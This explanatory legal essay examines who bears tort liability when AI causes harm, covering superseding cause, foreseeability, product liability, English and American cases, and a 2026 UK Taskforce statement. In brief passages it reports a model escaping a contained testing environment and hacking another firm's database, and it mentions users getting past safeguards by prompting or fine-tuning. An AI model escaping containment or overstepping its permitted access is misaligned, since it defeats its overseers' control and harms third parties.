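# Intervening human instructions and liability for harm caused by AI

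## Who stands between an AI model and the harm, and why does it matter?

Liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of private law that determines who, if anyone, must compensate a person injured by an AI system. Most of it belongs to tort law, the rules on when people must compensate others for harm they cause. An AI system rarely causes harm entirely by itself. Usually, after a company has trained the model, someone types a request, sets a task or builds the system into a hospital's software. Courts and legislatures now have to decide whether that later choice relieves the company of liability wholly, partly or not at all.

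### From the developer to the victim

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives y = 3x + 1 as the simplest sort. A modern AI model is also a function, but it contains a vast number of numerical weights, which are set by a learning algorithm rather than chosen by an engineer. The algorithm starts from more or less random values, compares the model's output with the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. After this first stage of training, the model can only predict the next fragment of a text. Further training enables it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for advice on making weapons. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the system around it.

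The next party is often a deployer, a business or professional that uses the system for its own customers or work. A deployer may train the model further on its own examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools such as a web browser. It may also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever a user types. The user then gives the instruction at issue. The system produces text, an image or code, or, if it is an AI agent, plans and carries out several steps with its tools. The person who suffers a loss may be the user or someone who never used the system.

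Real chains can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, divides the process into seven steps, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use, and notes that a separate firm may handle each one. In its example, a healthcare provider hires a contractor to build a tool for medical diagnosis. The contractor gets access to a large general-purpose model from its developer and fine-tunes it. A data company helps the provider prepare the training examples, and a software company writes the program around the model. Five organisations, possibly in different countries, have therefore contributed to the tool before a doctor uses it on a patient.

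Some chains are much shorter. A person who uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's site deals directly with the developer. There may even be no customer, as in Ramakrishnan's account of an OpenAI model that escaped from a contained testing environment in 2026 and hacked another company's online database.

Developers also differ in how much control they keep over their models. Most leading developers hold the weights on computers they control and let others use the model only through a website or a programming interface. They can then watch for suspicious requests, check a user's age or profession, and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up most of those powers. This matters legally because English courts consider a defendant's ability to prevent the harm, among other factors, when deciding whether it owed the victim a duty of care.

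### What an injured person must prove

The ordinary claim is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, uses a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road, and the case is simple enough to show every element:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some legal obligation of care. Drivers owe one to pedestrians and to other drivers.
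- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that obligation, here by looking at the phone.
- **Factual cause.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
- **Proximate cause.** The link between breach and injury was direct enough, as a matter of policy, for the law to attach liability to it. Defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.
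- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises.

Many lawyers count four elements of negligence because they treat factual and proximate cause as one. According to the UBC Wiki's entry on negligence, some scholars object that this combines two distinct ideas. The five-element list is more useful for AI and its users because nobody seriously disputes that the model was a factual cause of what it produced. The dispute is over proximate cause, which English lawyers usually call legal causation.

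Foreseeability is easier to establish in negligence than it sounds, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. A robot that shares a room with a baby might foreseeably hurt the baby somehow. The makers therefore have a better defence in arguing that they took every reasonable precaution, and so breached no duty, than in arguing that they could not have foreseen the injury.

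Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. One justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer it injures. The injured person must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect was both the factual and the proximate cause of the injury. Because proximate cause is required, a later human act matters here too. Whether the doctrine covers AI models is unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

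Neither country has written a new general law of torts for AI. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law American judges often follow, approved a project to state principles for assigning responsibility for AI harm. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026, a legal statement on harm that nobody set out to cause. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it concludes that courts can deal with such harm by extending existing law in small steps. The statement does not bind judges, and there are few English decisions yet to test it against.

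### One death, several causes

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Negligence* describes a driver, David, whose car veers and hits Sarah as she lawfully crosses the road. An ambulance picks her up. Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, fails to stop at an intersection and hits the ambulance, and Sarah dies of injuries from this second collision.

Under the but-for test, David and Kevin are both factual causes of Sarah's death. If David had kept his car straight, she would not have been in the ambulance, and if Kevin had repaired his brakes, she would not have died in it. The ambulance crew did nothing wrong, but they are also a factual cause, because Kevin would have missed them if they had taken another street. Everything without which the death would not have happened counts as a factual cause, and that is always a long list. The test does not rank these causes, so a court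 cannot use it to decide which of them should pay.

A court must settle three separate questions to get from that list to a judgment, and arguments about AI often confuse them. The first is whether the earlier party owed the victim a duty. If so, the second is whether the later human act cuts off the earlier party's liability. Lawyers call an act that does this a superseding cause. If the act does not cut off liability, the third question is how the parties share the loss, which is called apportionment. In the road example, the duty is clear because David and Kevin both owed care to other road users. The hard question is whether Kevin's neglect frees David from liability for the death (David is still liable for the injuries from the first collision). If it does not, both men are liable for the death, and a jury may have to assign each a percentage of the responsibility.

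When AI causes harm, it is often doubtful whether a particular defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a consumer who never dealt with it. But the Law Commission, in its example of an AI diagnostic tool, finds it unclear which of the firms behind the tool owe the patient a duty. The healthcare provider very likely does, but it may have used the tool as intended and been careful throughout. The company that prepared the data may have shaped the tool far more, but it is much further removed from the patient. Whether a duty exists also depends on the kind of loss. Ramakrishnan supposes that a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer. American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so on his reading the claim fails before a court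 considers causation.

In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson considered a terrorist group that uses a model for recruiting. He wrote that the model's creator could argue that the group broke the causal link to the harm by getting past the safeguards through elaborate prompting or fine-tuning. That defence can succeed even if the creator owed the victims a duty and was careless.

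When a company says that "the user did it", it may mean that it owed the victim no duty, that the user's act broke the chain of causation, or only that the user should bear most of the cost. The company pays nothing if it wins on duty or causation, but it usually still pays if it shows only that the user was more to blame. In some places, the victim can then collect the whole award from the company if the user has no money. A developer and a deployer can settle in their contract who will bear the loss, so the question between them may never reach a jury.

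### Why nobody can sue the system itself

Only a legal person can sue or be sued. A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, to which the law has given its own rights and obligations. AI systems have no such status. They owe no legal duties and have no money to pay a judgment. Anyone suing over harm caused by an AI system therefore has to bring the claim against a person or company in the chain of events that led to the harm.

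Vicarious liability makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The rule is an awkward fit for AI because it requires someone else to have committed a tort, and a system that is not a legal person cannot commit one. Some scholars would extend the rule to AI anyway.

Legal personality is a human invention, and legislatures and courts have already extended it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission sets out arguments for and against extending it to AI systems. If an AI system could be liable, this would fill the gaps that arise when serious harm occurs even though every human involved behaved reasonably. However, developers could use the system to avoid liability themselves, and a judgment against it would be worth nothing unless somebody had first given it assets. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced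 enough to justify the change. It also points out that a liability gap is not in itself a flaw in the law, since plenty of harm done by humans goes uncompensated because nobody was at fault.

Some people blame AI systems for harm, which matters in a country where juries assign fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them gave some to the system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide it again. Much of the AI's share went to the deployer, but some went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where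 a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. That range is too wide to support a precise estimate, and the participants neither heard lawyers nor deliberated together. Still, the result gives victims and users a reason to worry about trials in which jurors cannot assign fault to the AI.

### An instruction that comes before the harmful thing exists

When a generative AI system produces harmful content, the user has helped to make that content as well as to use it. The developer trains the model and the deployer writes its system prompt before the user types the instruction from which the system makes the letter, picture or program that does the damage. Apart from text that the model memorised from its training data, that content did not exist before the instruction. By contrast, a kitchen knife is complete when it leaves the shop, and a buyer who stabs someone with it has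 no part in making it. Similarly, the alleged snail in Donoghue v Stevenson was in the bottle before anyone bought the ginger beer.

Ramakrishnan uses a simple formula to illustrate the limits of the but-for test. If x = 2 in y = 3x + 1, the result is 7. The formula and the input are both but-for causes, since the result depends on each of them, but the test doesn't determine how much each contributed. An AI model's output likewise depends on the weights, the system prompt and the user's words, which come from up to three different parties. It is also harder to predict than the formula's result. Older rule-based programs gave the same output for the same input, as the Law Commission notes, while a machine-learning model's output can surprise both its developer and its user.

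Intervening human instructions cause the most difficulty in product liability, because the product must have been defective when the seller sold it. A developer can argue that the harmful text had not been written at that point. The claimant can reply that the defect is the model's tendency to write such text when asked, which was in the weights from the start. This reply is good when an ordinary request produces something dangerous, but weaker when the user spent hours working around the safeguards, since a determined enough person can get something harmful out of almost any general-purpose tool.

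The developer's continuing involvement is a reason to hold it liable even when a user's instruction led to the harm. A knife maker cannot watch each cut, but a company that runs its model on its own computers receives every instruction before the model produces anything harmful, and it can build the system to refuse. Although the user acts after the model is trained, the company can still prevent the harm after the user acts.

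How much the user contributes also varies enormously. Someone who dictates a false accusation and asks the system to polish it has supplied nearly all of the harmful content. In the Law Commission's example, someone who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday has set a goal and left the agent to choose the hotel, negotiate the price and pay. Henderson's 2023 Stanford HAI article expressly assumed models that take no autonomous action in the world. Developers now sell agents that do take such action, and a step the agent chose is much harder to describe as the user's own.

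## When does a later human choice free the earlier party?

Most later human acts do not free the earlier party from liability. A driver who injures a pedestrian usually stays liable even if the hospital then treats the injury badly, and the maker of a faulty heater cannot escape liability just because the customer switched it on. Cases are harder when the later person did something wrong or knowingly took a risk. Lawyers have three main tests for these cases, based respectively on how free and informed the later choice was, whether the earlier party could have foreseen it, and whether it was among the dangers that made the earlier party's conduct careless. The tests often give the same answer, but they differ most when someone deliberately misuses what the earlier party supplied.

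### A free, deliberate and informed act

The free-choice test comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A person who creates a dangerous situation is normally not responsible when someone else exploits it to cause harm, provided that the second person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, and the two are not working together. Hart and Honoré took this principle from ordinary speech. When an arsonist burns down a house with petrol from an unlocked garage, people say that the arsonist destroyed the house, although the fire would not have happened if the garage's owner had locked the door.

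According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law*, a highly abnormal event can break the chain of causation, just as a deliberate act can. The entry also gives a reason for wanting such a limit. If everyone whose help was necessary for a result shared equally in it, a student's success in an exam would belong as much to her parents, teacher and doctor as to her. There is also some evidence that people think this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds good support for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, abnormality and choice.

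The House of Lords adopted the test for English criminal law in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the dead man had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, argues that this test fits the decided cases badly. The man in *Kennedy* was an addict who wanted his next dose, so he is an odd example of someone choosing freely. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman remains responsible for the death. This is so even though the officer chose to fire, and even if the shot was careless enough for the hostage's family to win compensation from the police.

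The article's hardest example is *R v Wallace* (2018). A woman poured acid over her former partner, who suffered so badly that he later requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. Doctors had confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his wish was settled. On Hart and Honoré's wording, his choice, or that of the doctors who gave the injection, might well have freed the attacker from responsibility for his death. But the Court of Appeal left the murder charge to the jury, which had to decide whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

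Some scholars think judges should stop presenting such decisions as findings about causation and openly ask who ought to bear the risk, such as the risk of a hospital's mistake. The philosopher John Gardner, in another essay called *Causation in the Law*, calls this contrast between causation and policy false, since one of the law's long-standing policies is to make people answer for what they themselves cause. The argument matters more in practice in civil cases than in criminal ones. Kennedy was either guilty of manslaughter or not guilty, whereas a civil court can hold two people liable and divide the cost between them, so it has less need to pick a single responsible person.

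### Foreseeability and the American Restatements

American civil courts once came close to Hart and Honoré's position. In *Watson v Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway carelessly derailed a tank car, petrol ran into the street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a 2017 note in the *Texas Law Review*, says that most American courts have since given up this special treatment of intentional wrongs. They now ask whether the later act was foreseeable, and a crime often is. One court held that the sexual assault of a pupil could be a foreseeable result of poor supervision on a school trip. But the change is incomplete. In *Kent v Commonwealth* (2002), a police officer shot by a paroled murderer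 sued Massachusetts over the parole board's decision to release the man, and the court held that the shooting was too unforeseeable for the state to be liable.

The American Law Institute's Restatements, its summaries of the common law, show the same movement. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) gave judges a list of considerations in section 442. A later act is more likely to be a superseding cause if it:

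- produces a different kind of harm from the one that the defendant's carelessness threatened;
- looks extraordinary in hindsight;
- had nothing to do with the situation that the defendant created;
- was the wrongful act of a third person, especially a seriously blameworthy one.

Under section 447, someone else's carelessness does not free the defendant if the defendant should have expected it, or if a reasonable person would not find it highly extraordinary. Under section 448, a crime does free the defendant, unless the defendant should have realised that the situation would give somebody a chance to commit it. Under section 449, a later act, even a crime, does not free the defendant if its likelihood is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless. Judge Richard Posner, whom the Texas note quotes, gave the examples of a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal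 and a zoo that lets a tiger escape. Neither is freed by what the patient or the tiger does next.

The Restatement (Third), in its volume on physical and emotional harm (2010), made the idea behind section 449 the general rule. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, somebody else's misconduct. Section 29 limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious, and section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act also helped to cause the harm.

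Most lawyers learn this rule from the example of an adult who hands a loaded gun to a small child. The adult is careless because the child may shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable, because that is not the danger that made handing over the gun careless. In most negligence cases the rule gives the same result as a foreseeability test, since a risk that nobody could foresee would not make anyone careless. But under this rule the claimant must say exactly what the defendant did wrong and which danger made it wrong.

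### Third-party wrongs and suicide in English law

English courts have often required more than foreseeability when the later act was somebody else's crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on an island training exercise escaped at night while the officers in charge were in bed. They took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care. Lord Reid thought the later act had to be very likely, and an escape by boat was very likely on an island full of boats.

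In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), the Court of Appeal refused to make a council pay for damage done by squatters. The council's contractors had broken a water main, and the flood made a house uninhabitable. Squatters then moved in and wrecked it. The judges gave different reasons for their decision. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that the later act might have to be almost inevitable for the earlier party to be liable, while Lord Denning treated the question as one of policy and noted that householders usually insure against such damage.

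In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords addressed this problem partly through the duty of care. Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema, and vandals started a fire there that spread to neighbouring buildings. The company did not know that anyone had been lighting fires inside, and it won. Lord Goff said that people generally have no duty to stop strangers from harming others. He allowed exceptions, including one for a defendant who is responsible for the wrongdoer, as the officers were in *Dorset Yacht*. The exception that matters most for AI developers covers a defendant who carelessly creates a source of danger that a stranger may foreseeably set off.

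The courts have been more willing to impose liability where the later act was the victim's suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the police failed to take proper precautions with a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk, and he killed himself in his cell. A doctor had found no mental illness. The police argued that a sane man's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, which is what Hart and Honoré's words would suggest. The House of Lords disagreed because the police had a duty to guard against that act, but it halved the damages to reflect the prisoner's own responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became severely depressed after a machine injured him at work, and he killed himself almost six years later. His employer was liable for the death because the depression caused by the accident had impaired his judgment, so his decision was not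 fully free.

*Reeves* and *Corr* reach the same result for different reasons, and only *Reeves* depends on a specific duty to protect the person from himself. A claimant could argue either that an AI company had taken on responsibility for a vulnerable user or that its product had damaged the user's ability to choose.

### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final, non-binding statement on AI harms covers cases where a person misuses the system and cases where the system does something harmful by itself. These tend to support opposite conclusions about whether the earlier party is liable.

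The Taskforce compared a developer whose AI is misused to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but the criminal's independent decision will generally break the chain of causation, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. A developer or deployer is likewise unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the company to be liable.

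The Taskforce also considered Lord Goff's exception. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could create a source of danger by releasing a system without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm misuse could do, but expected such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the Taskforce believes, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a shipbroker that had sold an old ship knowing it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards. The court decided only that the claim was arguable, so the case is weak support for holding a developer liable, but it does show that courts could still extend the exception.

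The exception for a company with the power to prevent misuse could be wide, because many AI companies, unlike knife makers, can refuse a request. Its scope would depend largely on when a court thinks the company *should* have used that power, and the published summaries contain no test for this.

A developer is in a worse position when its system acts autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce compared an autonomous system with a child. A child's act usually does not break the chain of causation, even if it is deliberate. An English developer could therefore be better off if a criminal directed its system than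 if the system went wrong unprompted, so it has a strong reason to look for a human instruction to blame.

### One dangerous answer and three users

The tests are easier to compare on a single set of facts. Suppose a chatbot, asked about a common medicine, gives a daily dose large enough to poison an adult. Suppose also that its developer was careless and owed a duty to anyone who might take the medicine, and that nobody would have taken or given this dose without the chatbot's answer.

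The first user asks innocently, trusts the answer and takes the dose. The second sees a plain warning, above the answer, that chatbot doses can be dangerously wrong and that a pharmacist must check them, but takes the dose without consulting one. The third claims to be a nurse who needs the figure for a patient. He notices that it is far higher than the one on the packet, as he had hoped, and puts that amount in his flatmate's food.

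| Is the developer liable? | Free, deliberate and informed act | Foreseeability | Risk that made the developer careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User who ignores the warning | Probably | Probably, for reduced damages | Probably, for reduced damages |
| User who lies in order to poison | No | Depends on how the court describes the event | Depends on what the developer did wrong |

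The innocent user acted freely and deliberately but did not know the dose was toxic, so the developer remains liable even under Hart and Honoré's test.

The warned user knew there was some danger, but he did not know this dose was toxic and did not want to hurt himself, so his act was careless rather than an informed choice of the harm. On Hart and Honoré's approach, a careless act breaks the chain of causation only if it is also highly abnormal, and ignoring a warning is not. Someone who reads that this particular dose could kill him and takes it anyway is much closer to making an informed choice than someone who sees the same general notice above every answer. A good warning may also help the developer earlier in the case, as evidence that it took reasonable care.

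If the developer was also careless, the usual result is a reduction in compensation. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's example of an AI system that suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. The user, who knows of the hazard, drives across and gets stuck. The Taskforce thought a court could reduce the user's compensation for contributory negligence, the English term for a victim's own share of the fault. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce added that contributory negligence is never a complete defence.

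The tests can give different results for the lying user. His act was free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's principle frees the developer even if it expected people to do this. Under the risk test, the outcome can depend on how the flatmate's lawyer frames the claim, even though the facts are the same. If the developer's only fault was failing to check doses for accuracy, the obvious danger was that patients would poison themselves by accident, and a deliberate poisoning looks like a different danger. If its fault was letting anyone who claimed to be a nurse get a toxic dose, the lying user is the danger that made the developer careless. In England the flatmate would also have to bring the case within one of the Taskforce's exceptions.

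### How generally should a court describe the risk?

The flatmate's lawyer could instead argue that the danger was simply that somebody would swallow a toxic dose. On that description, accident and murder are the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an older version of this puzzle, in which someone wrongfully blocks a path and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker slips and falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by. The risk theory supports this only if being pushed into a canal is a different risk from falling into one, and the theory does not settle whether it is.

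Courts tend to describe accidents broadly when deciding whether they were foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly protected roadworks site. He hit a worker, who was severely burned by boiling liquid used there. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the accident would happen, because it was foreseeable that a car might enter the site and hurt someone. The House of Lords had taken a similar view in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), where a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned by an unexpected explosion. The court found it sufficient that a paraffin lamp could foreseeably cause burns.

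In AI cases, the outcome can depend entirely on how the user's act is described. No developer could predict the exact words a particular user will use to disguise a request, but every developer of a popular chatbot knows that some users will disguise their purpose, partly because there are so many users. If each of 10 million users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of lying to obtain a toxic dose, the probability that a given user does so is negligible, but the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%.

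The same arithmetic affects whether the developer was careless. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If P is the chance of one particular prompt, it will be too small to justify any safeguard. But a safeguard works against a whole class of requests, so P ought to cover all of the harms that it would prevent. This also suggests that, when deciding causation, the user's act should be described at the level of detail a careful developer would need for planning. An engineer can design against "a user will falsely claim to be a nurse" but can do little with a prediction as vague as "somebody will misuse the chatbot". If a user invents a trick that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, the developer can still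 defend itself by showing that it was not careless.

No authority requires courts to choose that level, and they differ on a related point. The Texas note distinguishes two approaches. Under the narrow one, the harm that occurred must be serious and likely enough to make the conduct careless by itself. Under the broader one, which American courts increasingly prefer, the harm need only be one of many risks that together make the conduct careless. The broader approach is worse for the developer of a general-purpose model, because thousands of individually unlikely misuses all count. Under the Taskforce's reasoning, however, a wide range of uses helps the developer because, as A&O Shearman explains, it may be difficult to show that any particular use was foreseeable.

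### Is a model's unpredictability an excuse?

Some developers may go further and argue that a machine-learning system's behaviour is a superseding cause of the harm, because the system can surprise even its developer. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe what would follow if such arguments worked. In their example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and it creates further AI agents that reproduce protected material on a huge scale. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Everyone involved could then avoid liability because the system acted autonomously.

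The argument that a developer could not predict exactly how its system would respond is too weak in most cases. Under *Derdiarian*, that uncertainty gains the developer little if it could have foreseen harmful misuse. Posner's tiger example answers the argument even better, because nobody can predict whom an escaped tiger will attack, and that is a reason to keep it in a cage. A developer that relies on its system's known erratic behaviour admits that it knew about a danger, and when that danger makes the release careless, the same behaviour cannot excuse the developer.

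The English debate has gone the same way so far, though not unanimously. In its response to the draft statement, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026) agreed with the Taskforce that a model's outputs are neither like storms and floods nor like the acts of human third parties. It warned against treating a system's newly learned behaviour as an intervening act, because injured people might then have nobody to sue. That argument rests on consequences, and a court could accept that some losses go uncompensated. Under the Taskforce's final position, a developer can still escape liability for *kinds* of act that were unforeseeable, so the result again depends on how generally the act is described. Unpredictability can also help a developer show that it took reasonable care. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure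 difficult to predict.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, raises a different objection to broad foreseeability. Other scholars have argued that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable in general even when nobody could foresee the particular one. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not settle how a court should divide the fault among several parties. The objection is correct, but it does not rescue the unpredictability defence, because dividing the fault is a later step. It has more force as courts move from superseding cause to percentages of fault. In the poisoning case, a jury might readily agree that the developer should have expected people to pose as nurses, but that alone would not show whether to assign the developer 5% of the responsibility or 50%.

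## When must a maker or publisher answer for what others do with its work?

People regularly use products in ways that the instructions forbid, and American courts have developed detailed rules about who then pays. A furniture maker should expect somebody to stand on a chair to reach a shelf, so it must make the seat strong enough for that, but it doesn't have to make the back strong enough to serve as a ladder. An AI developer that blames its user is in effect arguing that the user's conduct, like climbing the back of a chair, was something it didn't have to design for.

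### Designing for customers who ignore the instructions

A claim about misuse is usually a claim of design defect, meaning that the maker planned the product badly. Courts use two main tests for this, and they consider foreseeable misuse under both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's foreseeable dangers against its usefulness, and the claimant usually must identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have chosen.

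Misuse that the maker had no reason to expect generally defeats the claim. In some states the injured person must prove that the use was foreseeable, while in others the seller must prove that it was not. This could matter a good deal for AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how people misuse its model. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, many states let the injured customer recover reduced damages.

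Customers also alter what they buy. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it into the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer did not have to design a machine whose safety features nobody could bypass. The same court later limited that rule twice. In *Lopez v Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift because the maker had deliberately made the overhead guard removable. In *Liriano v Hobart* (1998), it held that the maker of a meat grinder might have to warn people against using the machine without its guard, even though someone else had removed it.

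The nearest AI equivalent is a customer who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can cite *Robinson* if removing the safeguards took real effort, but the victim can cite *Lopez* if the developer designed them to be easily removed. A customer may also fine-tune a model for a good purpose but do it badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model into a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. He compares the developer to the maker of a sound component that another company builds into a defective machine.

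A warning does not always protect the maker. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v Martinez* (1998), a mechanic was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to mount it on a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a verdict against the maker, because there was evidence of a safer design that its competitors already used. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability (1998), a maker that can reasonably remove a danger by design should do so instead of relying on a warning that will leave many people at risk. On this reasoning, a line under the chat box saying that the model makes mistakes is a poor defence to a danger that the developer could reasonably have removed.

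### Is an AI system a product?

These rules apply fully only to products. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as a tangible thing sold or distributed commercially. It also includes intangible things if people distribute and use them in much the same way, but it excludes services.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that in *Ameer v Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is one. In 2023, a federal judge in California ruled that certain design features of social media platforms are products or components of products. A month earlier, a California state judge had decided that the platforms are not products, but had let the negligence claims continue. The main ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), in which a Florida trial judge treated the app as a product at an early stage of the case, but only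 for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. According to the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective (2025), the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

The judge's distinction in *Garcia* works well for some complaints, such as a missing age check, which is plainly a feature of the app. It works less well when the complaint is that the model gave somebody a lethal answer, because the defect is then in the words.

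If a court decides that an AI system is a service, the victim has to prove negligence. This may matter less than it seems in a misuse case because, as Ramakrishnan points out, the risk-utility test is already close to negligence, despite the label "strict" liability. Classification matters more when the victim cannot identify what the developer did wrong or wants to sue a reseller that was not careless.

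Treating AI as a product would still leave gaps in liability where nobody has sold or commercially distributed the model. Ramakrishnan's examples include a thief who steals a model's weights and uses the model to kill people, and a developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive. Negligence can cover both cases. He cites *United States v Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory holding anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

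### Guns: knowing about crime and helping it

Gun makers have been more successful than almost anyone else in arguing that the customer was responsible. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (New York Court of Appeals, 2001), relatives of people killed with handguns had sued 49 manufacturers, arguing that the companies oversupplied handguns to states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York. A jury awarded damages to only one victim, Stephen Fox, and his mother. A friend had shot Fox, and nobody ever found the gun, so three manufacturers had to pay in proportion to their share of the national handgun market. Beretta's 6.03% came to $241,000.

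The court held that the companies owed the victims no duty of care in how they marketed guns. Thousands of people might sue, and a gun usually passed through a distributor, a shop and several later owners, or a thief, before anyone used it in a crime. The victims had not shown that different marketing would have prevented the shootings. The court also found that the guns were not defective, saying that "if anything, the problem is that they work too well". But it said a manufacturer might owe a duty if it knew, or had reason to know, that a particular distributor was consistently selling large numbers of guns to traffickers.

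In 2005, Congress gave the gun industry much broader protection in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. If someone fires a defective gun in a deliberate criminal act, the statute also makes that person's choice the sole proximate cause of the injury. Hart and Honoré would have reached a similar result from principle, but Congress imposed it on courts that might have decided otherwise.

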